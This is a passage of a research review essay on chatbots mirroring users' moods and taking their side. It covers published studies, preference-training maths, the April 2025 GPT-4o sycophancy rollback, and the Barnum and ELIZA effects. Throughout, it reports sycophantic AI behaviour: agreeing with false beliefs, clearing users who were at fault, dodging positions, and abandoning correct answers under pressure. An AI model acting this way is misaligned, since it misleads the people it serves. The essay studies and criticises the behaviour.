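Users decided which conversations to post, which could have made mirroring look more or less common than it was. Suppose a chatbot mirrors the user's mood in 40% of emotional exchanges. If users post 3% of the exchanges with mirroring and 1% of those without it, mirroring will appear in 67% of the posted exchanges. If they prefer to post replies that went wrong, and so post 1% of the exchanges with mirroring and 3% of those without it, mirroring will appear in 18%.

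Chu and colleagues acknowledge that the screenshots probably overrepresent sensational and boundary-testing exchanges. Comparing each reply with the chatbot's average helps rule out a chatbot that is always loving or cheerful, but it can't correct for users posting only the replies that matched their mood. The researchers also filtered out conversations in which the user showed no strong emotion, so the results provide little evidence about mild moods like that of the original regex message.

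### GPT-4 and questions in three tones

Screenshots also can't show what a chatbot would have replied if the user had sounded different, but an experiment can.

Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions and put them to the March 2025 version of GPT-4. One neutral question was whether coffee improves concentration. Bardol called this obvious in the positive version, and in the negative version called it dubious and invited GPT-4 to agree. GPT-4 answered each version once, then rated the position its own answer took as positive, neutral or negative.

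| Version of the question | Positive answer | Neutral answer | Negative answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50.0% | 48.1% | 1.9% |
| Neutral | 15.4% | 73.1% | 11.5% |
| Negative | 34.6% | 53.8% | 11.5% |

Negative questions rarely got negative answers, and they got positive answers more often than neutral questions did. Bardol calls this an "emotional rebound" and suggests that GPT-4 switches to comforting users when they sound negative.

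The wording of the questions makes that interpretation doubtful. Someone who calls the benefits of coffee dubious is expressing doubt, not necessarily a bad mood. If GPT-4 replies that coffee does help, the reply contradicts the user's opinion and counts as positive whether or not it is comforting. The high share of positive answers to positive questions may likewise reflect agreement with the user's opinion.

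The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. In the abstract, Bardol reports that about 14% of negative questions got negative answers, 58% neutral and 28% positive, but those are the shares for all 156 answers. Bardol also counts 21 negative answers in total, while the percentages in the table above imply only 13.

The finding on sensitive topics, such as justice and drugs, has a similar problem. Bardol reports that tone made almost no difference there, and one comparison supports this. The results for positive and negative questions were 0.53 apart on sensitive topics and 1.43 apart on everyday ones, with 0 meaning no difference. But in a separate table for the sensitive topics, 67% of negative questions got negative answers, compared with 8% of neutral questions and none of the positive ones, which would mean tone mattered a great deal. Bardol has released the data, so other researchers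 could check which analysis is right.

### Praise, blame and anger

For *How Human is AI?* (Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges, 2026), researchers recruited 200 people with supervisory jobs in the US in July 2025 and included 131 of them in the main analysis. Participants used GPT-4o to write a public statement for a toy company after one of its toys led to health complaints. They then asked it twice to improve the statement, using their own words to express a tone the researchers had assigned. Some stayed neutral, some expressed anger, and others told GPT-4o to be proud of its work or ashamed of it.

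Four raters who didn't know the assigned tone scored the improvement on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 2.84 after neutral requests, 3.32 after blame, 3.53 after anger and 3.70 after praise. Only the scores after praise and anger were significantly higher than those after neutral requests.

The raters judged how much the statement improved, not whether GPT-4o's tone matched the participant's. A statement to worried parents shouldn't sound angry, even if the person asking for it is. It's also unclear whether emotion caused the improvement. Someone told to be angry may complain about a specific paragraph, while someone told to be neutral may just ask for a better version. The researchers controlled for the length of the requests, but not for how specific they were.

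In a second task, participants asked GPT-4o whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might destroy the business. Bernays and colleagues write in their abstract that anger made GPT-4o give less priority to the company's interests and that blame made it emphasise the public interest more. But in their results section, they report that anger reduced the emphasis on the public interest and blame reduced the emphasis on the company's. The overall differences between tones were only marginally significant (p = 0.053 and 0.056).

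Afterwards, participants wrote an email without AI to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten an important product test. Raters scored the emails for negative emotion on a five-point scale. Emails from people who had blamed GPT-4o averaged 2.21, compared with 1.38 for people who had praised it. Their emails were also more hostile (2.08 compared with 1.21) and expressed more disappointment (2.78 compared with 1.61).

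The tone people used with the chatbot appears to have carried over into a message to another person. Bernays and colleagues report these differences between blame and praise, not between either one and the neutral tone, so blaming a chatbot may make people harsher, praising it may make them kinder, or both. The email task also made it unusually easy for the tone to carry over, because participants had just practised telling GPT-4o off for poor work and then had to respond to a subordinate's mistake. Because participants were told which tone to use, the study doesn't show that users catch a mood from the chatbot.

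### Does an emotional prompt change the answer?

In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues tested whether a user's emotion affects how often a model answers correctly. They put a short emotional sentence, such as "I feel like crying over this mess", before questions on maths, medicine, reading, common sense and social situations. The main tests used Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

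Most of the changes were small. On school maths problems, DeepSeek scored 94.97% without an emotional sentence, 95.42% with a sad one and 94.77% with an angry one. Changing "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" made little further difference on medical questions. Sentences written by people had much the same effect as those written by GPT-4o. Results varied more on questions about social situations, but no emotion consistently helped or harmed all the models.

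The right emotion can still help a model answer a particular question. The researchers trained a small program to add whichever emotional sentence it predicted would help the model with each question, and this gave more reliable gains than using the same emotion every time. But real users express what they feel, which may not be the emotion that would help the model.

Rude prompts have produced less consistent results. *Mind Your Tone* (2025) found that ChatGPT-4o answered rude prompts more accurately than polite ones. An earlier study by Yin and others found that very rude prompts made ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 2 less accurate. The two studies also used different insults, so the difference in models may not be the only reason their results differ.

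In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Dobariya (2026) also measured the length of the answers. They gave four models the same 570 multiple-choice questions in seven tones, from flattering to threatening. Accuracy varied by at most three percentage points within any model, but length varied by up to 44%. GPT-4o's answers averaged 291 tokens after flattery and 223 after a rude prompt.

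GPT-4o may have replied curtly because the rude prompt told it not to "give any extra text", rather than because it was matching the user's tone. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave longer answers to the rude prompt than to the neutral one, which is further evidence that chatbots don't generally answer rudeness with brevity.

### Why the findings differ

The studies tested systems from different years and looked for different effects.

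| Study | Systems | Date | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Character.AI, Replika, Chai and others | Posts from 2022–2023 | Emotion in the reply |
| Blevins and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 3 | Published 2025 | Length and wording |
| Bardol | GPT-4 | March 2025 version | Position taken in the answer |
| Bernays and colleagues | GPT-4o | Tested July 2025 | Improvement in a text |
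| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-V3.2 | Published April 2026 | Correct answers |
| Kumar and Dobariya | GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | Published July 2026 | Correct answers and length |

The results from companion chats and accuracy tests differ mostly because they measure different things. A chatbot could open with "Oh no, that sounds awful", solve the maths problem correctly and show no effect in Zhao and colleagues' results. They acknowledge that effects may be larger where style or perceived empathy matters. The difference also comes from the prompts, since "I feel like crying over this mess" has nothing to do with a question about saving for a holiday, whereas a user's sadness in a companion chat is often the subject of the conversation.

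Companion chatbots and general assistants may also differ less than they seem. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general assistant from 2025, eight test messages. In one, the user called its last answer completely unhelpful. Claude's internal activity shifted towards calm, and it thanked them for being direct. In another, the user was amazed that 3,000-year-old honey was still edible, and Claude responded with similar excitement. The companion chatbots also mirrored joy much more than anger. Eight messages are too few to show how often Claude does this, but both studies suggest that chatbots mirror good moods more than bad ones.

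Researchers could test this directly by sending the same joyful, sad and angry messages to a companion chatbot and a general assistant, then scoring all the replies with the same emotion classifier, which should include calm as a category. They would need current models, because even the 2026 studies of Claude, emotional prompts and rudeness tested models released in 2025 or earlier. Developers can change a chatbot's tone with new training or instructions, so a Replika screenshot from 2022 doesn't reliably show how much Replika mirrors users now.

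## Why do chatbots take the user's side, and what does it cost?

Suppose the person with the regex adds a theory: "Third rejection today. These companies obviously share a blacklist." A chatbot could match the bitter tone without agreeing that a blacklist exists. If it says the user is right to be suspicious, it endorses a belief that nothing in the message supports. Many people would still enjoy that reply, and the way developers train chatbots can turn this small advantage into a habit of agreeing.

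### How preference training rewards validation

In preference training, developers usually start by showing people two answers to the same message and asking which is better. They use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

A standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry rule:

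P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores, or rewards, of the two answers. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, they choose A 73% of the time.

Say that raters compare a validating answer to the blacklist message with a candid one, and 60% choose the validating answer. Running the rule backwards gives the gap between the rewards:

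r_A − r_B = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.41

If developers then trained the chatbot only to maximise reward, it might end up producing strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. They therefore often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

average reward − β × drift

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best solution multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(reward ÷ β), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers:

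new odds = old odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

If the original model was equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, training makes the validating answer about 58 times as likely as the candid one. Two raters in five wanted the candid answer, but the trained chatbot would give it less than 2% of the time. With β at 1, the chatbot would match the raters' split of 1.5 to 1. If the original model instead gave the validating answer only once for every 100 candid ones, the same training with β at 0.1 would raise the validating answer's share to about 37%.

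These formulas simplify real training. The Bradley–Terry rule assumes that raters share the same tastes and differ only by chance. But a 60% vote could come from six people in ten who always want support and four who never do, and a single score would describe neither group. The second formula assumes that training reaches the best possible solution, but developers may stop well before that. The value of β also means little unless we know the scale of the rewards, and a chatbot chooses among far more than two answers.

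The 60% figure is invented, but there is evidence that raters lean this way. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined datasets of people's choices between answers and found that those choices reward several kinds of sycophantic behaviour.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

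OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, described the model's replies as overly supportive but disingenuous. The company's fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, said that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. Someone who suspected they had been blacklisted might have come away angrier and more certain of it.

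The update combined several changes, including more recent data and better use of feedback and memory. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

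Invented numbers show how a change in weighting could have this effect even when users' tastes stay the same. Suppose the primary signal favours the candid answer by 0.5, while thumbs-up data favours the validating one by 0.41. If the primary signal counts for 80% of the total reward and thumbs-up data for 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.32. With β at 0.1, a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer ends up giving the candid one about 24 times as often. If the weights are 40% and 60% instead, the validating answer leads by 0.05, and the model gives about three validating answers for every two candid ones.

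OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. It was researching mirroring and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on a chatbot), but hadn't made that work part of its launch checks. It also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That was weak reassurance, because users can like a model that is sycophantic.

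The best warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talked to the model and said it "felt" slightly off, though the company hadn't specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive results from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to change its training and standing instructions to discourage sycophancy. It began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user tests looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase and a choice of personalities for users.

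OpenAI published no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed to it or how well the new checks would have caught it.

### How often do chatbots validate, compared with people?

Cheng, Yu and their colleagues built a test called ELEPHANT to measure social sycophancy, which they define as excessively protecting a user's "face", or desired self-image. Older tests mostly checked whether a model agreed with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Questions about how to handle a coworker or a partner have no established correct answer, so ELEPHANT compares models' replies with people's.

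The researchers gave 3,027 personal questions to eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The questions came from earlier collections that included answers written by people. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer, human or machine, showed certain behaviours:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures or empathises without criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Uses hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% |
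| Suggests only ways of coping or thinking differently | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

For example, after several bad falls and a near miss with a car, a longboarder asked how to become more fearless. GPT-4o offered strategies for building confidence, while a human respondent pointed out that fear was normal and useful.

The gap in reassurance is large, but part of it may be harmless. Another user asked how to stop overthinking when people don't text back, and GPT-4o said it was "completely understandable" to feel anxious. That counts as sycophantic in ELEPHANT, though a kind friend might say the same. The human answers also came from strangers, who may be blunter than friends. Cheng and colleagues use those answers only as a point of comparison and don't treat them as correct.

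Their second test deals with conduct, so the result is harder to explain as kindness. On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers took 4,000 posts, half of which had a top comment blaming the writer. In that half, the models said the writer wasn't at fault in 42% of cases on average, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. One writer had left bags of rubbish hanging from a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o said the writer wasn't at fault and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

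A top comment is one popular opinion, and Reddit users may be harsh judges. The researchers also tried to reduce the sycophancy with different instructions and further training, but some kinds were hard to remove.

### Does the problem start before preference training?

If preference training were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic during that stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The models first learn to predict text, then learn to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning, and then go through preference training. The table gives each model's average on four ELEPHANT measures. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

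| Model | After text prediction | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Most of the increase came before preference training. The researchers also tested whether the models echoed users' opinions and whether they gave up correct answers when users objected. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

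Yang and colleagues then looked for the source in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that made the model more sycophantic when they added it and less so when they subtracted it, much as Sofroniew and colleagues did with Claude's emotions. The datasets that activated this direction most strongly were all sets of example answers. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove those examples caused the behaviour.

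The jump in the table may also be partly due to the format, because the researchers put questions to the first versions as plain question-and-answer text and to the later ones as chat. Another possible source is the training examples. OpenAI describes using example answers written by existing models in its own training. If those models have already had preference training, a new model can pick up their agreeable habits by imitation, and in this kind of study the habits would appear to come from the earlier stage.

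Even so, the results weaken the simple explanation that raters made chatbots sycophantic. Preference training can amplify sycophancy, as the formula shows, but these models had most of it before that training. Preference training may have a larger effect when a company adds thumbs-up data from its own users than when developers train small models on a fixed set of comparisons.

### What happens when developers train for warmth

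Developers who want a friendlier chatbot may make it more sycophantic even without using preferences. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models to imitate the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and a Qwen model.

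They tested each model before and after this training on questions with clear answers. The warm models' error rates were 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 on questions that invite common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.43 points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%.

Next, they added a sentence about the user to each question. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

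False beliefs also made the problem worse. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In an example from the paper, a user says they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm one expresses sympathy and tells them they're right.

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, apart from the smallest Llama, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Warm answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average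 effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

Chatbots most likely take the user's side because warmth and agreement go together in what people write. People often soften bad news or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so a model that learns to sound like a close friend may learn this habit too. Zhao and colleagues found that an emotional sentence barely changed how accurately ordinary models answered, which suggests that a user's sadness may be a bigger problem in models that developers have made warm.

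The study leaves some doubt about how much this matters in everyday use. Companies may have more careful ways to make a model friendly, and few real messages combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question. On the other hand, the researchers trained their models on general conversations, while a companion chatbot's developer might use much more intimate ones.

### When a chatbot knows that the user is sad

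*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tests how a model's criticism changes when a stored note or an earlier message reveals the user's mood. It compares each model's judgment of a stranger with its reply to a user who had done the same thing, rather than comparing models with people.

The researchers began with 200 posts from r/AmITheAsshole. They first asked each of seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator", using five versions of the instruction, and took the majority verdict. They then gave the model the same post as an ordinary message from a user. GPT-4.1 judged whether each response implied that the user had done wrong.

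When replying to the user, the models often dropped criticism they had made of the narrator. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 27.7% of cases, GPT-5 in 40.6% and Llama 3.3 in 46.3%. The reverse was rare, occurring in 4.0% of cases for Llama, 3.5% for GPT-5 and none for Claude.

These figures may overstate the softening. The models had instructions to comment on the narrator, but the user's message came with no instructions. A reply that doesn't mention wrongdoing counts as clearing the user, even if the model would have criticised them when asked.

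The next step avoids this objection because only the information about the user's mood changed. The researchers added a note to the models' standing instructions saying that the user had recently been feeling sad, angry, lonely, distressed, joyful, content or optimistic. The models then withheld even more criticism. Loneliness had the largest effect, adding an average of 12.9 percentage points, followed by distress at 10.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most sensitive, with increases of 17 to 25 points depending on the mood.

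One post came from a juror who had recognised the defendant as a bully from college, said nothing, and pushed the rest of the jury towards a conviction. When a model judged the juror as the narrator of a story, it called this highly unethical and possibly illegal. When it replied to the juror as its user, it said disclosing the connection might have been beneficial. When it also had a note that the user had been feeling sad, it said it was natural to have feelings about the outcome.

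Even joy added 7.8 points, so the effect isn't limited to users who seem vulnerable. Any personal detail might make a model gentler. Testing a note with no emotional content, such as one saying the user had recently taken up gardening, would show how much of the increase comes from mood.

The researchers also used 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. A note about the user's bad mood rarely made a model switch from disagreement to agreement on these posts. More often the model stopped taking a position, which the researchers call evasive sycophancy. Gemini restated the user's opinion and called the issue complex. DeepSeek turned to the user's feelings, and GPT-5 asked questions that changed the subject. Among the opinions GPT-4o had rejected when judging them independently, the share on which it took no position was 63 percentage points higher with a note that the user was angry.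 It had rejected fewer than 40 opinions, though, so that figure is based on about two dozen replies.

How a model learned about the user's mood also mattered. Claude withheld only a little more criticism when its standing instructions mentioned the mood, but the increase was 16 points when the user had mentioned feeling distressed earlier in the conversation.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

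A flattering reply might do no harm if users discounted it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on the effects of such replies, with 2,405 participants in the US. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had blamed the person who posted about it, then read a reply that either supported or criticised that person's conduct. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or a critical model, over eight rounds of live chat.

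Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how right they felt they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how the supportive group's ratings differed from the critical group's.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
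| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" reply | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat had the smallest effects but is the closest to real use. Its supportive model endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do. In messages that participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. This may be because the supportive replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

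Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment. Participants often described the supportive models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They rated supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were 13% more willing to return to the model that gave them. If raters in preference training react the same way, they will favour the answers that make people less willing to apologise.

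The comparison has no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from the critical replies making people more apologetic rather than the supportive replies making them less so. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people tended to read those as support. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have had good reason not to apologise. The experiments also measured people's intentions shortly after one conversation, not whether they made up with the other person.

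### Acknowledging a feeling without endorsing a belief

A chatbot can still acknowledge feelings. Someone with three rejections in a day has reason to be upset, and saying so is kind and accurate. Sympathy becomes a problem when it turns into support for a claim or an action.

A sycophantic answer to the blacklist message might be, "You're right to be suspicious. Three rejections in one day can't be a coincidence." A cold one might be, "There is no blacklist," which claims more than the chatbot can know and doesn't improve the user's mood. A better reply would be, "Three rejections in one day is rotten, and I can see why you're looking for an explanation. But separate companies often turn people down on the same day, and nothing you've told me points to a blacklist. Did any of them give you feedback?"

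The better reply accepts the disappointment and the wish for an explanation, but not the explanation itself. Its first sentence alone would be true, but the user could easily take it as agreement, as the participants did with neutral replies, so the reply has to disagree explicitly.

Some evidence suggests that this combination works. In the first experiment with imagined conflicts, the critical reply came in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral one. The style made no significant difference to how participants judged the conflict, so the friendly tone didn't noticeably weaken the criticism. This is compatible with the warmth-training study, which tested something different. Cheng's team wrote warm replies and controlled their content, whereas Ibrahim's team trained models for warmth and found that the content changed too.

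Models can also combine sympathy with criticism without special help. Li and colleagues used a classifier to score how strongly each reply expressed an emotional reaction, such as compassion. Replies that disagreed with the user scored relatively high, and replies that simply agreed scored lowest. The models were therefore often sympathetic when they criticised someone, though they also hedged more.

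It is hard to train a model to be reliably both warm and accurate. When Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer through instructions, accuracy usually fell less than it did with training, but the results were inconsistent. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They didn't test either idea and say it is an open question whether such methods would work.

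### How do models score in 2026?

Researchers tested several models for sycophancy in 2026, but most of the models were older. The newest ones that Li and colleagues tested, between January and May, were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. Although OpenAI released GPT-5 after the GPT-4o rollback, GPT-5 dropped its criticism more often than any other model except Llama. The three open models that Yang and colleagues tested had final ELEPHANT averages of 74% to 87%, and they gave up correct answers under pressure from the user 43% to 68% of the time.

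Anthropic's study of personal guidance found an overall sycophancy rate of 9% in conversations from 2026. Comparing this rate with the much higher ELEPHANT scores can't show whether Claude is less sycophantic than the open models, because the methods differ. Anthropic's classifier checked whole conversations on many subjects for sycophancy, while ELEPHANT counts individual behaviours, including sympathetic remarks, in answers to questions that researchers chose.

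A score may not even apply to every version of the same model. Researchers usually test models through an API, which developers use to build a model into their own software, while most people use an app or website. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares the two, using 1,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts whose writers the forum had blamed and 1,000 pairs of posts that describe the same conflict from opposite sides. The pairs are useful because they don't depend on Reddit users being right. A model that clears both people in the same quarrel is probably siding with whoever is talking to it.

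## How much of the fit does the user supply?

If a model tells each person in a quarrel that they weren't at fault, both may feel understood, although neither reply depended on who was right. Similarly, a hurt user and an amused one might each take the same joke about a bad day as a response to their own mood. A reply can therefore feel personal without being tailored, because the user supplies the connection.

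### One personality sketch for 39 students

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes an experiment with 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire about things like hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

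On a scale from 0 to 5, the students rated how well the sketch captured their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it a 5, 18 a 4, four a 3 and one a 2, for an average of 4.26. They accepted an average of 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. *The Barnum Effect*, a set of lecture slides, gives an average of 4.2 for replications in the 1970s and 1980s.

People accept a general description as an accurate account of themselves when they think somebody prepared it for them. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. Forer's students also credited the questionnaire for the sketch, and all but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 as a way of revealing personality. Even the student who accepted only five of the statements gave it a 4.

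In Forer's class, 35 of the 39 students agreed that they were self-controlled on the outside but worried and insecure inside. A chatbot can make a similarly structured statement about a mood, such as "You're laughing it off, but I can tell it stings." This would suit most people who had just typed "Third rejection today lol", because an amused user is probably a little stung and a hurt one may well be trying to laugh. Either could conclude that the chatbot is good at reading moods.

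The comparison isn't exact, since Forer's students were judging a description of their lasting traits, given to them by their own teacher. A joke usually makes no explicit claim about the user, so the user has less to disagree with. But people don't always accept general statements about themselves. Only 12 students agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic.

### The ELIZA effect

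The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a computer program with understanding that it doesn't have. Weizenbaum's *ELIZA* (1966) describes keyword rules, including one for "I am" that could turn "I am sick of rejections" into "How long have you been sick of rejections?" That reply sounds concerned, but the rule would respond to "I am sick of oranges" in the same way.

ELIZA's replies could seem more specific than Forer's sketch because they contained the user's own words. The role of therapist helped too, because a therapist can answer with a question without seeming ignorant. The user then had to work out why the question was relevant, and could easily credit the program with that reasoning.

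Weizenbaum hoped that explaining the program would make readers re-evaluate it. He later wrote that even very brief use of a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", a remark quoted in *The Therapist That Was Never Alive*. The remark was his interpretation of what he had seen and doesn't indicate how many users reacted that way.

Joseph Weizenbaum argues in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that how much understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. Someone who wants a quick laugh before going back to work may need the chatbot to understand very little.

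### How many jokes would fit by chance?

In an invented example, 100 users each have one chat with a chatbot. It jokes in 20 of the chats, regardless of mood, and half of those jokes happen to suit the user. Ten users could then feel that the chatbot had read their mood, even though it inferred nothing about it.

Now suppose the chatbot responds to mood. Half of the users would welcome a joke, and the chatbot jokes with 32% of them but only 8% of the others. It still makes 20 jokes, but 16 of them now suit the user.

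| Chatbot | Jokes that suit | Jokes that misfire | Share that suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores mood | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Responds to mood | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Responds to mood perfectly | 20 | 0 | 100% |

If the chatbot responds to mood, 16 users could feel that it read theirs, compared with the ten we would expect if it didn't. None of the 16 can tell from their own chat whether the joke matched their mood by luck.

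This makes a single fitting joke fairly weak evidence that a chatbot responds to mood. Such a joke happens in 16% of chats with the responsive chatbot and 10% of chats with the one that ignores mood, so it is 1.6 times as likely with the first. Someone who starts out thinking both kinds are equally likely should raise the probability that the chatbot responds to mood from 50% to 62%. A misfire is more informative, because it happens in 4% of chats with the responsive chatbot and 10% with the other. It should instead lower the probability to 29%.

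The result also depends on the joke. A mild one might suit nine users in ten, whatever their mood. A chatbot that ignored mood would then get 18 of its 20 jokes right, and one that inferred mood perfectly could get only two more right.

### What users post and remember

Stories online can't show whether a chatbot responds to mood or ignores it, because users choose what to post and nobody knows how many chats they chose from. Suppose users post 20% of the jokes that suited them and 2% of those that misfired. In 10,000 chats, the chatbot that ignores mood would produce 200 posts about fitting jokes and 20 about misfires. The one that responds to mood would produce 320 and 8. Fitting jokes would make up 91% of the posts in the first case and 98% in the second, so both sets of posts would look like evidence of mood-reading.

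Counting the posts doesn't help much either, because the chatbot that ignores mood would also lead to 320 posts about fitting jokes if people had 16,000 chats with it. At these invented rates, the million or more conversations with Emma and Nora would produce at least 100,000 fitting jokes by chance.

Memory might filter a user's own chats in the same way. Someone might hear 20 jokes from the chatbot that ignores mood, ten of which happen to suit their mood. If they later remember 80% of the hits and 30% of the misfires, they will recall eight hits and three misfires. That makes the success rate they remember 73%, close to the 80% success rate of the chatbot that responds to mood.

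It is plausible that users mostly remember the jokes that suited their mood, since a joke that lands is more striking than one they skim past. Forer's experiment offers only indirect support. Three weeks later, he asked 32 of the students to write down their ratings from memory. Half of the 16 who had given the sketch a 5 remembered a lower rating, and nobody remembered a higher one. By then they knew about the trick, and Forer thought their memories had changed to protect their self-esteem. So people may misremember how well something fitted them, though the errors here made the fit seem worse.

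A user could avoid both problems by recording every joke as it comes, including the flat ones. If each joke had a 50% chance of suiting the user by coincidence, 16 or more out of 20 would do so only about 0.6% of the time. But someone who mostly chats when cheerful might find that nearly every joke suits them, so they would also need to know how often a joke would suit them by chance.

### Feeling heard by an AI

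What users believe about a reply can affect how it feels. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of the words from the effect of beliefs about who wrote them. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with. Each then received a reply from either Microsoft's Bing Chat or another participant who had been told to make them feel understood. The researchers kept the two kinds of reply similar in length and labelled each reply as coming from a human or Bing Chat, sometimes falsely.

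In all, 456 people rated their replies. A Korean university statistics course, *실험 & 통계 분석 실습* ("Experiments and Statistical Analysis Practice"), reanalysed the public data. The table shows the average ratings for feeling heard on a seven-point scale.

| | AI | Human | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the reply | 5.74 | 5.17 | 0.41 |
| Who the label said wrote it | 5.13 | 5.81 | 0.49 |

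The effect size here is Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual ratings vary. For the label:

d = (5.81 − 5.13) ÷ 1.38 = 0.49

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the average person who saw a human label felt more heard than about 69% of those who saw an AI label.

The label had almost the same effect whether a person or the AI had written the reply. Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, note that participants felt equally heard by AI and human replies when the labels were correct. The AI's better wording roughly offset the penalty from the AI label. So the preference for human replies that Rao and colleagues describe is a preference for the human label.

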